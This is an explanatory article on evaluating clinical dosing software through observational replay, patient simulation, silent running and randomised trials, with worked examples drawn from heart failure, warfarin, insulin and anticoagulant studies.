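In *Eligibility and GDMT up-titration success in heart failure*, Weidenhammer, Prausmüller and colleagues (2025) looked for common obstacles to higher doses in 900 patients at a Vienna clinic and estimated how many in each group would survive five years.

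| Obstacle to higher doses | Estimated five-year survival |
|---|---|
| None | 71.5% |
| Slow heart rate | 78.9% |
| High potassium | 68.0% |
| Low blood pressure | 50.4% |
| Poor kidney function | 30.4% |
| More than one of these | 14.7% |

Comparing high and low doses without accounting for these obstacles would wrongly attribute much of the difference in survival to the drugs. The Michigan score partly avoids this error because it does not mark patients down for not taking a drug that is unsuitable for them under the rules. A score of 100% may therefore mean only that the algorithm has no further advice to give. Of the 257 GUIDE-IT patients who scored 100% at their first visit, 41 took neither an ACE inhibitor nor an ARB. The group's average systolic pressure was 102, compared with 122 for everyone else.

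Confounding can therefore make high scores look either less or more beneficial than they are. They look less beneficial if a frail patient with a systolic pressure of 90 scores 100%, and more beneficial if a frail patient with a pressure of 115 and unrecorded dizziness gets a low score.

The reason for a low dose can matter as much as the dose. *Improvement in left ventricular ejection fraction after pharmacological up-titration* reports that 94% of heart failure patients on the full dose of an MRA survived three years, compared with 79% of those who needed the drug but received less. Survival was 88% among patients who received less because their symptoms had improved and they no longer needed the drug. Patients also differ in whether they take their tablets, keep appointments and can afford treatment, which can all affect both dose and survival.

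When Dorsch and colleagues adjusted the HF-ACTION result for a standard risk score, it hardly changed. The measured risk factors are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but adjustment cannot remove the effect of anything the researchers did not measure.

### The 2026 follow-up

Ali and colleagues applied a later version of the algorithm to the electronic records of patients at the University of Michigan's advanced heart failure service between July 2021 and October 2024. Of 2,970 patients, they excluded 1,219 who already scored 100% and 399 without data on the severity of their heart failure. Of the remaining 1,352, 582 died or were admitted to hospital during follow-up. The rate of these events per 100 person-years was 44.1 in the third of patients with the lowest scores, 39.5 in the middle third and 31.8 in the highest.

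Each ten-point increase in the first score was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.93, or 0.96 (0.92 to 0.99) after adjustment for age, sex, race, ethnicity, severity of heart failure and other illnesses. Adjustment therefore removed roughly 40% of the association, and better measures of severity might have removed more. The original study's hazard ratios are similar when converted to the same scale, at about 0.91 in GUIDE-IT and 0.95 in HF-ACTION.

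Ali and colleagues also followed changes in the score over time. One analysis used each patient's running average. Another used a marginal structural model, which weighted patients so that those with high and low scores had similar recorded severity at each stage. Both found a stronger association, with a hazard ratio of 0.88 per ten points. This may be because treatment over several months matters more than treatment on one day. It may also be because doctors hold back treatment when they see a patient getting worse in ways the record does not capture, which weighting cannot correct for.

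The average score rose from 59% at the start to 81% after three years. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that the score tracks improving treatment, but the average may also have risen because sicker patients, who had lower scores, died or left the clinic. The algorithm may have influenced some of the prescriptions in the study, because the hospital uses it in a dashboard for clinicians and a tool for patients.

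The follow-up makes it more likely that the score identifies patients at higher risk in ordinary care. But Ali and colleagues analysed only the score, not the individual recommendations, so their study does not show whether the unfollowed advice in GUIDE-IT was right.

### Austrian telemonitoring rules

How researchers count matches can greatly change the result. *Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support Rule-set for Medication Adjustments* (Kropf, Modre-Osprian and colleagues, 2015) studied six rules from INTENSE-HF, an Austrian trial in which heart failure patients sent in daily measurements from home. One rule advised a higher beta-blocker dose if the heart rate exceeded 70 on five days out of seven. Another advised more diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, after a weight gain of more than 2 kg in two days.

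The analysis covered 15 patients over 4,450 days. Kropf and colleagues grouped alerts on consecutive days into 195 episodes and checked whether physicians had made the advised change.

| Advice | Episodes | Physician made the advised change |
|---|---|---|
| Raise ACE inhibitor or ARB | 26 | 6 |
| Lower ACE inhibitor or ARB | 9 | 1 |
| Raise beta-blocker | 81 | 13 |
| Lower beta-blocker | 1 | 0 |
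| Raise diuretic | 42 | 1 |
| Lower diuretic | 36 | 9 |
| All | 195 | 30 (15%) |

Yet the paper reports a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 92%, because it calculates both by day. If an episode lasted ten days and the physician made the advised change once, all ten days counted as correct, while a change outside any episode counted as only one missed day. Specificity was high largely because 87% of days had no alert and no change. The 30 matching episodes account for only about 35% of the 86 medication changes physicians made.

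The physicians could see the advice during the trial, so this was not a pure replay, and some of the 30 matches may have happened because they followed the advice. Kropf and colleagues had earlier run the rules on older records from patients whose doctors had received no advice, but they could not tell from those records whether a doctor had considered the change the rules recommended and rejected it.

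### Two Swiss hospital evaluations

An expert panel's judgement can replace the next prescription as the reference standard. In *Development and retrospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system*, Skalafouris, Blanc and colleagues (2022) used a panel's review of 315 patients at Geneva's university hospital. The panel had found 909 possible drug problems, including interactions, duplicate drugs and wrong doses. The researchers turned 700 of these into 366 rules and ran the rules on the same patients' records.

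The rules produced 4,051 alerts, of which 540 matched a problem the panel had found. That is a positive predictive value of 13.3%, which is the rate a pharmacist reading every alert would experience. The paper's abstract instead gives the median across rules, which is 50%. In that median, a rule with one correct alert and one false alarm counts as much as a rule with 189 false alarms. Twenty rules produced half of all the false alarms.

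Rules that used only prescriptions had a median positive predictive value of 100%, compared with 15% for those that added laboratory results and 3% for those that added vital signs. Nobody checked the alarms counted as false, so some may have been real problems that the panel missed.

The rules found 77% of the problems they were written to detect, but they would probably find a smaller share in new patients, because the researchers used the same 315 patients to write the rules and to test them. Of the 366 rules, 290 concerned a problem that only one patient had.

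Somsak's study at the cantonal hospital in Aarau used a different standard, a script that worked out when each kidney-related alert should have appeared. Somsak compared the script's results with the alerts the live software had produced in 2022. Seven alerts had no false alarms. But the alert for anti-inflammatory painkillers in patients with very poor kidney function had a sensitivity of only 45%. Someone had accidentally removed "as needed" prescriptions from the check during an update, so the software missed patients who took the painkillers only when in pain.

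Replay worked as verification because it found that fault, but whether the alerts were useful is a separate question. The seven alerts appeared 176 times. The software closed 55 of these automatically, and pharmacists sent 40 of the other 121 (33%) to a doctor. Somsak classes the remaining 81 as clinically irrelevant, including alerts about patients who had already gone home.

### What would have happened otherwise

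Suppose the rule advised 10 mg of lisinopril for the invented woman, her doctor kept her on 5 mg, and four months later she was admitted to hospital with heart failure. The higher dose might have prevented the admission, made no difference, or raised her potassium and put her in hospital sooner. Her record contains only what happened on 5 mg, so reviewing it cannot show what would have happened on 10 mg.

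Researchers can compare a patient whose doctor did not raise the dose with similar patients whose doctors did, but the doctors may have chosen differently because the patients were different. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning doses at random.

In titration, the missing information also affects every later step. On 10 mg, the woman's systolic pressure might have fallen to 106 by her next visit, and the rule would have kept the dose there. In the record she is still on 5 mg with a pressure of 124, so the rule advises 10 mg again. If her doctor never changes the dose, replaying ten visits tests the first increase ten times but never tests the second. Replay therefore cannot show whether the rule would raise her dose too quickly, stop in time or reverse a harmful increase.

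## Simulated patients and silent running on live data

Simulation can test later steps of a titration that replay cannot, because a model of the body responds to whatever dose the software advises. Silent running applies the software to real patients' data as it arrives but hides the advice from their clinicians so that it does not affect care.

### A warfarin rule that overshoots

Warfarin takes days to reach its full effect, so a patient's INR lags behind the dose. A hypothetical rule with a target INR of 2 to 3 raises the daily dose by 1 mg if the INR is below 2, lowers it by 1 mg if the INR is above 3, and otherwise keeps it the same.

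An invented patient starts on 5 mg, the right dose for him. His INR would settle at 2.5 on 5 mg, 3.2 on 6 mg and 4.1 on 7 mg. In this simple model, the INR moves a quarter of the remaining way towards its settling value every two days.

| Day | INR | Advice | INR would settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Start 5 mg | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | Raise to 6 mg | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | Raise to 7 mg | 4.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | Keep 7 mg, test again on day 14 | 4.1 |
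| 14 | 3.6 | Lower to 6 mg | 3.2 |

The patient spends several days above his target range, with a higher risk of bleeding, although an expert who saw only one row of this table would probably accept the advice. If nobody had changed the dose, his INR would have reached 2.0 on day 8 and settled at 2.5. The fault is that the dose increases are only two days apart, which no single test case can reveal.

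*Warfarin Quality Metrics for Hospitalized Older Adults* reports that overshoots like this were common among older inpatients in one health system and were associated with poor outcomes.

A rule can allow for the delay. *Effects of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant therapy* gives an example from a real dosing scheme. A patient has taken 5 mg a day for four days and has an INR of 2.6. That is already within the usual target range, but the scheme halves the dose, presumably because the INR is still rising. On day 8 the INR is 2.0, so the scheme raises the dose from seven tablets a week to eight and schedules another test for day 15.

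### Building a virtual patient

The invented patient above always takes his tablets on time and responds to them in the same way. Augustin, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing*, built a more demanding warfarin simulator from five parts:

- a model of 53 components of the blood, including warfarin, vitamin K and clotting factors, and how they interact;
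- differences between patients, such as age and the genes that affect their response to warfarin;
- changes from day to day, such as how much vitamin K a patient eats, which can counteract the drug;
- departures from the plan, such as late doses and late blood tests;
- measurement error in the INR.

A simulated trial compared three ways of choosing warfarin doses, none of them based on written rules. The best used a mathematical model of how the body handles warfarin and updated it with each patient's INR results. By the end of the trial, 75.1% of its patients were within the target range, compared with 47.0% for a neural network that chose doses from patients' characteristics alone.

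Augustin and colleagues fitted all three methods to data from the simulator they later used for testing, so that they could attribute any failure to the dosing method and not to a mismatch between simulated and real patients. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing the methods but do not predict results in a real clinic.

Research on dosing software has used virtual patients mainly for insulin advice. The best-known simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padua. According to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*, the FDA approved it in 2008 as a replacement for animal trials, and it comes with ten virtual adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Each virtual patient is a fixed set of numbers describing traits such as body weight and sensitivity to insulin.

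Researchers can put the same simulated patient through the same month several times. *Pre-Ramadan time-below-range stratifies the simulated pump basal-rate dose–response during Ramadan fasting* simulated a Ramadan fast for each of 30 virtual patients at 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of their usual background insulin.

Simulation can also expose a dangerous method before anyone uses it. *Estimating a Personalized Basal Insulin Dose from Short-Term Closed-Loop Data* (2022) tested a way of calculating a daily insulin dose from a short period on an automatic pump. With 48 hours of data, most virtual patients did well, but the dose was too high for three, and their glucose fell dangerously low. With only 24 hours, 78% of the doses were too high.

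### Simulated and real results for insulin advice

*Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* (Tyler and Jacobs, 2020) reviews two systems that researchers tested on both virtual and real patients. Both systems base their advice on similar earlier cases instead of written rules. "Time in range" is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| System | Virtual patients | Real patients |
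|---|---|---|
| ABC4D, time in range | 75.2% to 81.9% | 55.0% to 60.9% (not statistically significant) |
| ABC4D, time with low glucose | 0.3% to 0% (not significant) | 5.0% to 3.6% (not significant) |
| Tyler and Jacobs's system | Time in range 59.5% to 79.8% | 25% fewer episodes of low glucose (P = 0.051) |

ABC4D improved time in range by about the same amount in the simulator (6.7 percentage points) as in people (5.9). But before they used the software, the virtual adults had low glucose only 0.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the real patients. Low glucose was so rare in the simulator that the simulation was a weak test of whether the software's advice prevents it.

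A simulator may also leave out the mistakes real patients make and the effects of exercise. Tyler and Jacobs cite a study in which 64% of patients miscalculated the insulin they needed for a meal. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator accepted by the FDA does not include physical activity, which can lower glucose for hours. Other groups have built simulators that include it.

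*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* describes one of these simulators. Its designers checked it by pairing real patients with virtual twins of similar weight and insulin needs. Both received the same meals and exercise while the same algorithm controlled their insulin, and their results did not differ significantly. The check is sensible, but the metamodel paper reports that there were 20 real patients and indicates that the designers had also used their data to build the simulator. With so few patients, a test could easily miss a real difference.

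Simulating more patients does not reveal risks that the simulator's equations leave out. *A one-size-fits-all artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes* (2022) describes a 52-week simulated trial of an automatic insulin system with a million participants, none of whom spent more than 1% of the time with seriously low glucose. If the equations leave out something that makes real patients' glucose fall, the results for all million participants are missing its effect.

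### Simulating the clinic

A model of the body assumes that someone does the blood test and acts on the result. A care pathway simulation also models those steps, with their queues, staff and delays. Suppose a lisinopril rule requires 50 potassium tests a week at a clinic that can do only 40. After 20 weeks, 200 patients will be waiting, a five-week backlog. Some will have just moved to a higher dose, and nobody will know whether their potassium is rising.

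Few developers run such simulations. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reviewed studies found in a May 2023 search. At least 886 of them developed or evaluated decision support, but only 21, fewer than 3%, simulated the care pathway. Most of the 21 concerned emergency care or cancer, and none had dose titration as its stated aim.

Nineteen of the 21 studies measured effects on patients, ten measured effects on how the service ran and six measured costs. None measured effects on clinicians, such as workload or burnout, but five included clinicians as an input, for example through the probability that a doctor would see an alert and follow it. That probability can determine the result, because advice that would help every patient helps only half of them if doctors follow it half the time.

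The 3% covers only some kinds of simulation. The reviewers searched mainly for artificial intelligence terms, so they may have missed studies of written rules. They also rejected studies that did not simulate a clinical workflow, which would exclude most of the insulin studies above.

### Old and new code on the same live data

Simulation may never produce the situation that triggers a fault, so Screven, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined it with silent running in *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*. They studied Trio, free software that controls an insulin pump. Trio doses automatically instead of advising a clinician, but its dosing code is largely rule-based, and the same tests would suit software that advises on doses.

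The team had rewritten the code in another programming language and fixed faults along the way. In simulation, the two versions gave almost identical results, and the 30 virtual patients spent 84.9% of the time in range with either. They then ran both versions on live data from eight users between March and December 2025. Only the original version could affect the insulin dose.

Across 736,480 runs of the four main parts of the code, the two versions gave noticeably different results 1,931 times (0.26%). Most of the differences were in the calculation of how much insulin was still active in the body, and 99.7% of those came from one fault in the old code, which left out some pump events. The differences were large enough to matter clinically in about 0.03% of that calculation's runs, or roughly 100.

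Some of the other differences came from rounding, which can affect any rule with a fixed cut-off. One rule leaves the pump rate unchanged if the new rate is within 20% of the current one. When the new rate is almost exactly 20% higher or lower, a tiny difference in arithmetic can determine whether the pump rate changes by 20% or not at all.

Screven and colleagues also explain how fixing a fault can cause harm. If the software underestimates the effect of insulin, users may change their settings to compensate. Once the fault is fixed, those settings can lead to an overdose. The researchers therefore adjusted the virtual patients' settings to suit the old code before testing the new code, and they deliberately kept some known faults in the new version. Fixing a fault could cause similar harm in a clinic where staff have learned to correct for software that usually advises too little.

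Like regression tests, this comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both versions share. The runs also covered only situations that the eight users met.

### What silent tests record

*STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, specifies a frozen system, meaning nobody changes it during the test. If someone does, the results before and after the change come from different versions of the software.

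Few published studies describe silent tests of medication rules, and those that do mostly use them to count alerts or measure existing practice:

- **Opioids and benzodiazepines.** *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)* describes two silent periods of a month each. The software recorded the drug, the prescriber, the place, the type of visit and the risk factor that would have triggered the alert. The team used the first month to check the programming and the second to check that the risk criteria were well set.
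- **Kidney injury.** *Development and initial implementation of electronic clinical decision supports* covers alerts that ran silently for 30 days on 14 hospital units in Calgary. The team counted alerts by severity and location, and recorded which drug orders would have prompted a warning.
- **Laboratory monitoring.** Steele and colleagues, in *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*, ran rules about drugs and blood tests silently in Denver for 17 weeks in 2002, then showed doctors the alerts. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* reports that doctors ordered the relevant tests 39% of the time in the silent period. The figure rose to 51% once they could see the alerts.

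The Denver study shows why it is useful to record what clinicians do during the silent period. Without the 39% figure, a reader might credit the alerts with every test that doctors ordered. Alert counts also show whether staff could cope with the volume, but they do not show whether the advice was right.

To judge that, reviewers need to know exactly what data the software had at the time, so the log should contain the inputs as the software read them, the age of each result, the rule that applied, the advice and the time. It should also include patients for whom the software gave no advice. Reviewers should again choose a dose before they see the software's.

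### The review of 75 silent evaluations

Silent tests of medical software vary widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in 2026, screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that described a silent evaluation. The 75 articles came from 16 countries, according to *STEP*. Most reported technical measures such as positive predictive value and sensitivity. Far fewer checked the output against what was true of the patients in the clinic, and those that did varied in thoroughness. The review found no formal guidelines for such tests.

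Several people who wrote the review belong to CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, which aims to write that guidance. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals can use a silent trial to test how a system performs on their own patients, choose alert thresholds, check that the system fits the clinic's work and look for unfair results between groups. They write about artificial intelligence, but rule-based software can fail for the same local reasons, such as a laboratory that reports potassium late.

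The University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI* also proposes extending silent trials beyond accuracy to human factors, cost, law, ethics and environmental effects, and calling this broader test a "translational trial". Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard" because so many systems fail at that stage. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), she says she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

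Researchers could learn something about how clinicians respond by showing the silent advice to clinicians who are not treating the patient, but those clinicians would not be making a real decision under time pressure.

### The Seoul anticoagulant study

Jeong, Heo and colleagues' study, published in September 2026, comes closer to a full check of medication rules on real prescriptions. The software collects prescriptions every hour and shows any alerts to the pharmacists who check orders, so the study was not strictly silent. The pharmacists decide whether to contact the doctor. The software combines written rules with a machine-learning model, and either can trigger an alert. The rules check factors such as kidney function, weight and drug interactions. The model, trained on 75,200 prescriptions from 2020, estimates whether a pharmacist would need to intervene.

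In late 2023, Jeong and colleagues ran a pilot in which the software produced 667 alerts. Pharmacists judged 583 of them (87.4%) technically correct. The faults included outdated laboratory results and miscalculated treatment durations. The team revised nine rules and added six.

They then tested the finished software at the Seoul hospital on two days in 2024, and at two other South Korean hospitals, called B and C. Two pharmacists reviewed each alert and judged its quality at several levels:

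- **Technically correct:** the patient's data really met the conditions for the alert.
- **Clinically relevant:** the alert raised a concern that a pharmacist should check.
- **Clinically useful:** it led to a closer review and helped the pharmacist make a decision.
- **Needing intervention:** the prescription contained an error that a pharmacist had to act on.

| | Seoul, 2 days | Hospital B, 5 days | Hospital C, 5 days | Hospital C, 1 later day |
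|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 466 | 966 | 417 | 31 |
| Alerts | 88 | 310 | 117 | 7 |
| Technically correct | 88 (100%) | 309 (99.7%) | 109 (93.2%) | 7 (100%) |
| Clinically relevant | 78 (88.6%) | 243 (78.4%) | 107 (91.5%) | 6 (85.7%) |
| Clinically useful | 76 (86.4%) | 82 (26.5%) | 77 (65.8%) | 6 (85.7%) |
| Needing intervention | 12 (13.6%) | 82 (26.5%) | 22 (18.8%) | 4 (57.1%) |

As with the Lille alerts, the positive predictive value in Seoul depended on the standard used, and was 100% by one standard and 13.6% by another. The 100% figure serves mainly as verification.

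That figure covers only the alerts that appeared. The right dose of some anticoagulants depends on why the patient takes them, which the software had to infer from the record. Among 284 prescriptions for these drugs in Seoul, the inferred reason matched the documented one in 252 (88.7%). A wrong inference could stop an alert from appearing, and a check of the alerts that did appear would not find the missing one.

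The pharmacists also seem to have interpreted "useful" differently at the different hospitals, although they had trained together. At hospital B, the number of useful alerts equalled the number needing intervention, whereas in Seoul it was 64 higher. Pharmacists at hospital B may have counted an alert as useful only if they had to act on it, so the fall from 86.4% to 26.5% may be weak evidence about the software.

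### Twelve errors out of twelve

At least two pharmacists also reviewed every prescription, including those without an alert, to look for errors the software had missed. It had caught all 12 errors in Seoul, all 82 at hospital B and all 26 at hospital C.

With only 12 errors, the 95% interval for the Seoul sensitivity starts at 73.5%, so the software might miss about one error in four. If it caught only 80% of errors, it would have about a 7% chance of catching all 12, and if it caught 90%, the chance would be 28%. The result from hospital B is stronger, with an interval that starts at 95.6%. For the four errors on the later day at hospital C, the interval starts at 39.8%.

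These intervals account only for chance. The article does not say whether the pharmacists who looked for errors could see the alerts. If they could, they may have examined flagged prescriptions more closely and passed others too quickly. An error that both the software and the pharmacists missed would not count as a false negative, so the estimated sensitivity would be too high.

The article also does not report how many errors the rules caught without the learned model, which contributed to 122 of the 310 alerts at hospital B. The perfect score therefore applies to the rules and the model together, and the rules alone may have missed some errors.

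### How long a silent run must last

Jeong and colleagues kept their tests to a few days because checking every prescription took so much work. By the 3 ÷ n shortcut, ruling out a miss rate above 1% would require the software to catch about 300 independent errors without missing any. At the Seoul rate of six errors a day, that would take 50 days, and two pharmacists would each have to check about 11,650 prescriptions.

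Researchers can reduce the work by reviewing every alert but only a random sample of the other prescriptions. If they check one in ten of these and find two missed errors, they can estimate that the software missed about 20. The estimate is rough because it is based on only two errors. *Assessment of a hybrid decision support system using machine learning* describes a French study that focused on checking whether prescriptions the software had classified as low risk were free of serious problems.

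Rare harmful advice also takes time to appear. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, software that advises on 20 doses a day has about a 45% chance of producing one in a month and needs about 150 days to reach a 95% chance. Some situations, such as the arrival of new doctors or an update to the laboratory system, depend on when the software runs instead of how many doses it advises on, so a long run at a quiet clinic may find faults that a short run at a busy hospital misses.

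### When silent advice reveals a danger

If the software advises doubling lisinopril for a patient whose potassium is 5.8 during silent running, the advice can't harm the patient because clinicians don't see it. The team should find the cause, correct it and start the count again. They should also check the log for other cases of the same fault.

The harder case is when the software is right and the treating doctor has missed something. Suppose it advises halving the dose for that patient, but the doctor has not seen the potassium result and the patient is still taking the full dose. Hiding the advice would protect the study but put the patient at risk. Before they start, the researchers need to decide which findings are urgent, who will check them and how quickly that person must contact the treating doctor. They also need to check the log often enough to act on urgent findings, because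 a check at the end of the month would be too late for this patient.

Contacting the doctor changes the patient's care, so what happens next no longer shows what would have happened without the software. The researchers can still judge the advice from the data available when the software gave it, and should report how often they had to contact a doctor. If they are doing this every few days, they have a reason to end the silent run early and start a closely supervised trial.

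## Trials and what clinicians do with the advice

Once clinicians can see the advice, its effect depends on what they do with it and on how patients respond. Suppose software advises the right dose increase for 90 of 100 patients who need one. If doctors prescribe it for half of those 90, and four in five of the patients prescribed it take the new dose, only 36 of the 100 take the right dose.

A randomised trial measures the combined result of all these steps. Because the software is assigned at random, the control group shows roughly what would have happened without it, which replaying past records cannot show. If the result is disappointing, though, the trial may not reveal which step failed.

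Researchers often randomise doctors or wards instead of patients, because a doctor who learns from the advice about one patient may then treat patients in the control group differently. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so, like repeated visits by one patient, they provide less information than the same number of patients of different doctors. These trials therefore need more patients.

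### Blood pressure advice in kidney disease

In *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues tested rules much like the invented lisinopril rule at 15 primary care practices linked to a Boston hospital. When a clinician opened the record of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high systolic pressure, the software checked the patient's current drugs. For a patient on 5 mg of lisinopril, it advised 10 mg. The software preselected the orders for the new dose and a blood test, and clinicians who declined had to give a reason.

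The researchers randomised 174 clinicians and small teams, who saw 2,026 eligible patients in a year. In the control group the alerts ran silently, so the same rules selected the patients in both groups.

| | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in systolic pressure after 180 days | −14.6 mm Hg | −11.7 mm Hg |
| Blood pressure below 140/90 | 50.4% | 47.1% |
| Patients for whom the clinician took a recommended action | 49.9% | 34.6% |
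| Patients with an order for an ACE inhibitor, an ARB or a thiazide diuretic | 24.8% | 10.0% |

The 2.9 mm Hg difference was statistically significant (P = 0.005), but the difference in the share of patients with controlled pressure was not (P = 0.23). Without a control group, the software would have seemed to lower pressure by 14.6 mm Hg, but four-fifths of that fall also occurred in the control group, where nobody saw the alerts. Patients entered the study on a day when their pressure was high, and a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one even if treatment stays the same. Samal and colleagues consider the 2.9 mm Hg effect too small to matter to an individual patient but useful across a population.

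The trial provides much less evidence about harm. The paper gives no counts of side effects such as high potassium. The researchers had planned to compare kidney function after 180 days but dropped the comparison because too many results were missing. Clinicians had ordered the blood test for only 68% of patients and the urine test for 11%.

It is also unclear how much the dose advice itself contributed. The alert displayed the patient's diagnoses of kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, and Samal and colleagues acknowledge that this reminder alone might explain the effect. A control group that saw the diagnoses without the advice would have shown whether the advice added anything.

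### Insulin advice compared with specialists

In surveys, Advisor Pro's insulin pump settings differed from physicians' settings about as much as the physicians' settings differed from one another. *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* reports a 2020 trial of patient outcomes, which randomised 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes. Every three weeks for six months, 54 received new settings from the software and 54 from physicians at specialist centres.

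The table adds insulin doses from Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020). The figures for HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months, come from the NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020), a press release from the group that ran the trial.

| | Software | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
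| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| Readings below 54 mg/dL | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Severe diabetes-related events | 0 | 3 |
| Mealtime insulin per day | 29.6 units | 26.6 units |
| Fall in HbA1c (percentage points) | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The software was non-inferior to physicians on both glucose measures. For time in range, the published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval from about 6 percentage points worse than the physicians to 3 points better. HbA1c fell in both groups, and the two falls differed by only 0.13 points, which chance could easily explain. The press release reports that the fall was statistically significant only with the software, but this does not show that the software was better.

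The severe events were two episodes of severe hypoglycaemia and one of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. They are weak evidence that the software is safer. If both groups faced the same risk, three events in three different patients would all occur in the same group about a quarter of the time. By the 3 ÷ n shortcut, no events in 54 patients is compatible with a true six-month rate of up to about 5.6%.

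According to the University of Ljubljana's *Important discovery in diabetes treatment*, a doctor also remotely approved the settings the software recommended before patients received them by text message. If a doctor stopped a dangerous recommendation, the error would not appear in the patient's glucose readings. A hospital that used the software without this check therefore could not rely on the results.

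Both groups also had their insulin adjusted every three weeks, so the trial cannot show whether either did better than patients in ordinary care. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* adds that the developers have not fully disclosed the algorithm. A charity paid for the trial, but the money came through DreaMed, the software's maker.

Machine-learning software for type 2 diabetes has had a similar result. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a trial of 149 adults, glucose control was no worse with the software than with senior physicians.

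### When patients reject the dose

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a randomised trial of ABC4D, the insulin adviser that had earlier done well on virtual patients. Adults with type 1 diabetes used ABC4D and an ordinary dose calculator for 12 weeks each, in random order. Among the 33 people analysed, the share of daytime spent in the target glucose range rose by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and 1.9 with the calculator, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.53).

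The participants accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's meal doses and 93.5% of the calculator's. They also made larger cuts to ABC4D's doses. Its doses may have been no better than the calculator's, or they may have been better but too unfamiliar for people to trust. Simulation could not have revealed such distrust, because a simulated patient always takes the recommended dose.

### Heart failure trials and who chose the dose

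In *A Novel Intelligent Two-Way Communication System for Remote Heart Failure Medication Uptitration*, Smeets, Storms and colleagues (2018) tested CardioCoach at a Belgian hospital. Patients sent in their weight, blood pressure and heart rate from home every day. For three months, the software used decision trees to propose a dose every two weeks, alternating between the patient's beta-blocker and ACE inhibitor. A nurse reviewed every proposal before the dose changed.

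The researchers randomised 25 patients, 15 to CardioCoach and 10 to usual care. One CardioCoach patient dropped out early. The software made 72 proposals for the other 14.

| Proposal | Number |
|---|---|
| Raise the dose | 1 |
| Do not raise the dose | 4 |
| Nurse to decide because of abnormal readings | 48 |
| Nurse to decide because of missing data | 18 |
| Nurse to decide because of an abnormal blood result | 1 |

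Smeets and colleagues call the system safe because there were no adverse events and no wrong proposals to raise a dose. But the software proposed only one increase, and no adverse events in 14 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. The paper reports that nurses confirmed 50 of the 72 proposals. At least 45 of those 50 must have been proposals that left the decision to the nurse.

After six months, 50% of CardioCoach patients and 40% of control patients were on the full recommended beta-blocker dose. For ACE inhibitors, the figures were 42% and 40%. The trial had too few patients for either difference to mean much. The control patients also attended a specialist heart failure clinic that was already good at raising doses. Smeets and colleagues had given the rules a large safety margin, and they conclude that later versions could use less restrictive limits.

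The trial exposed practical problems that a test on invented patients would miss. The technical call centre phoned the 14 patients 831 times, mostly about unrecorded medication. Patients had not taken 807 of 10,825 scheduled doses. The usual reason was that someone, such as their family doctor, had changed the prescription outside CardioCoach, so the software's list of current drugs was sometimes wrong.

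A larger Canadian trial had much better results, but clinicians chose the doses. *The Effect of Using a Remote Patient Management Platform* (2024) reports on Medly Titrate, which randomised 108 heart failure patients to remote titration or usual care. Within six months, 82.1% of the remote group had completed titration, compared with 53.8% of the usual care group. The median time to completion was 3.4 months with remote titration and 5.5 months with usual care. The remote group had 45% fewer hospital admissions than the usual care group (95% interval 3% to 69% fewer) and about as many urgent visits.

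*Impact of Remote Titration Combined With Telemonitoring* (Artanian, 2020) describes the method in a pilot with the trial's first 42 patients. Patients in both groups used Medly, which applies written rules to send patients instructions about their readings and alert clinicians when someone gets worse. Only the remote group received a phone call every two weeks, in which clinic staff changed the medication using Medly's data. During the pilot, the remote group had 99 calls and 20 visits for titration, against 44 visits in the control group.

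Medly Titrate is therefore good evidence for frequent remote titration by clinicians who can see patients' home readings. It did not test rules that choose a dose, so developers of such rules cannot use it as supporting evidence.

### Software-assisted medication review

*Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)* (Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 2,008 hospital patients aged 70 or over in four European countries. Each had at least three chronic conditions and took at least five drugs. The researchers randomised 110 groups of patients, each under one hospital doctor. In the intervention groups, a research doctor and a pharmacist used software to check prescriptions against published criteria for drugs that older people should stop or start. They discussed the recommendations with the hospital doctor and the patient.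 The whole process took an average of 97 minutes per patient.

The review found inappropriate prescribing in 789 patients. Two months later, 491 of them (62.2%) had at least one recommendation carried out, usually to stop a drug. The share of recommendations that were carried out may be lower, because the 491 include any patient who had only one of several carried out.

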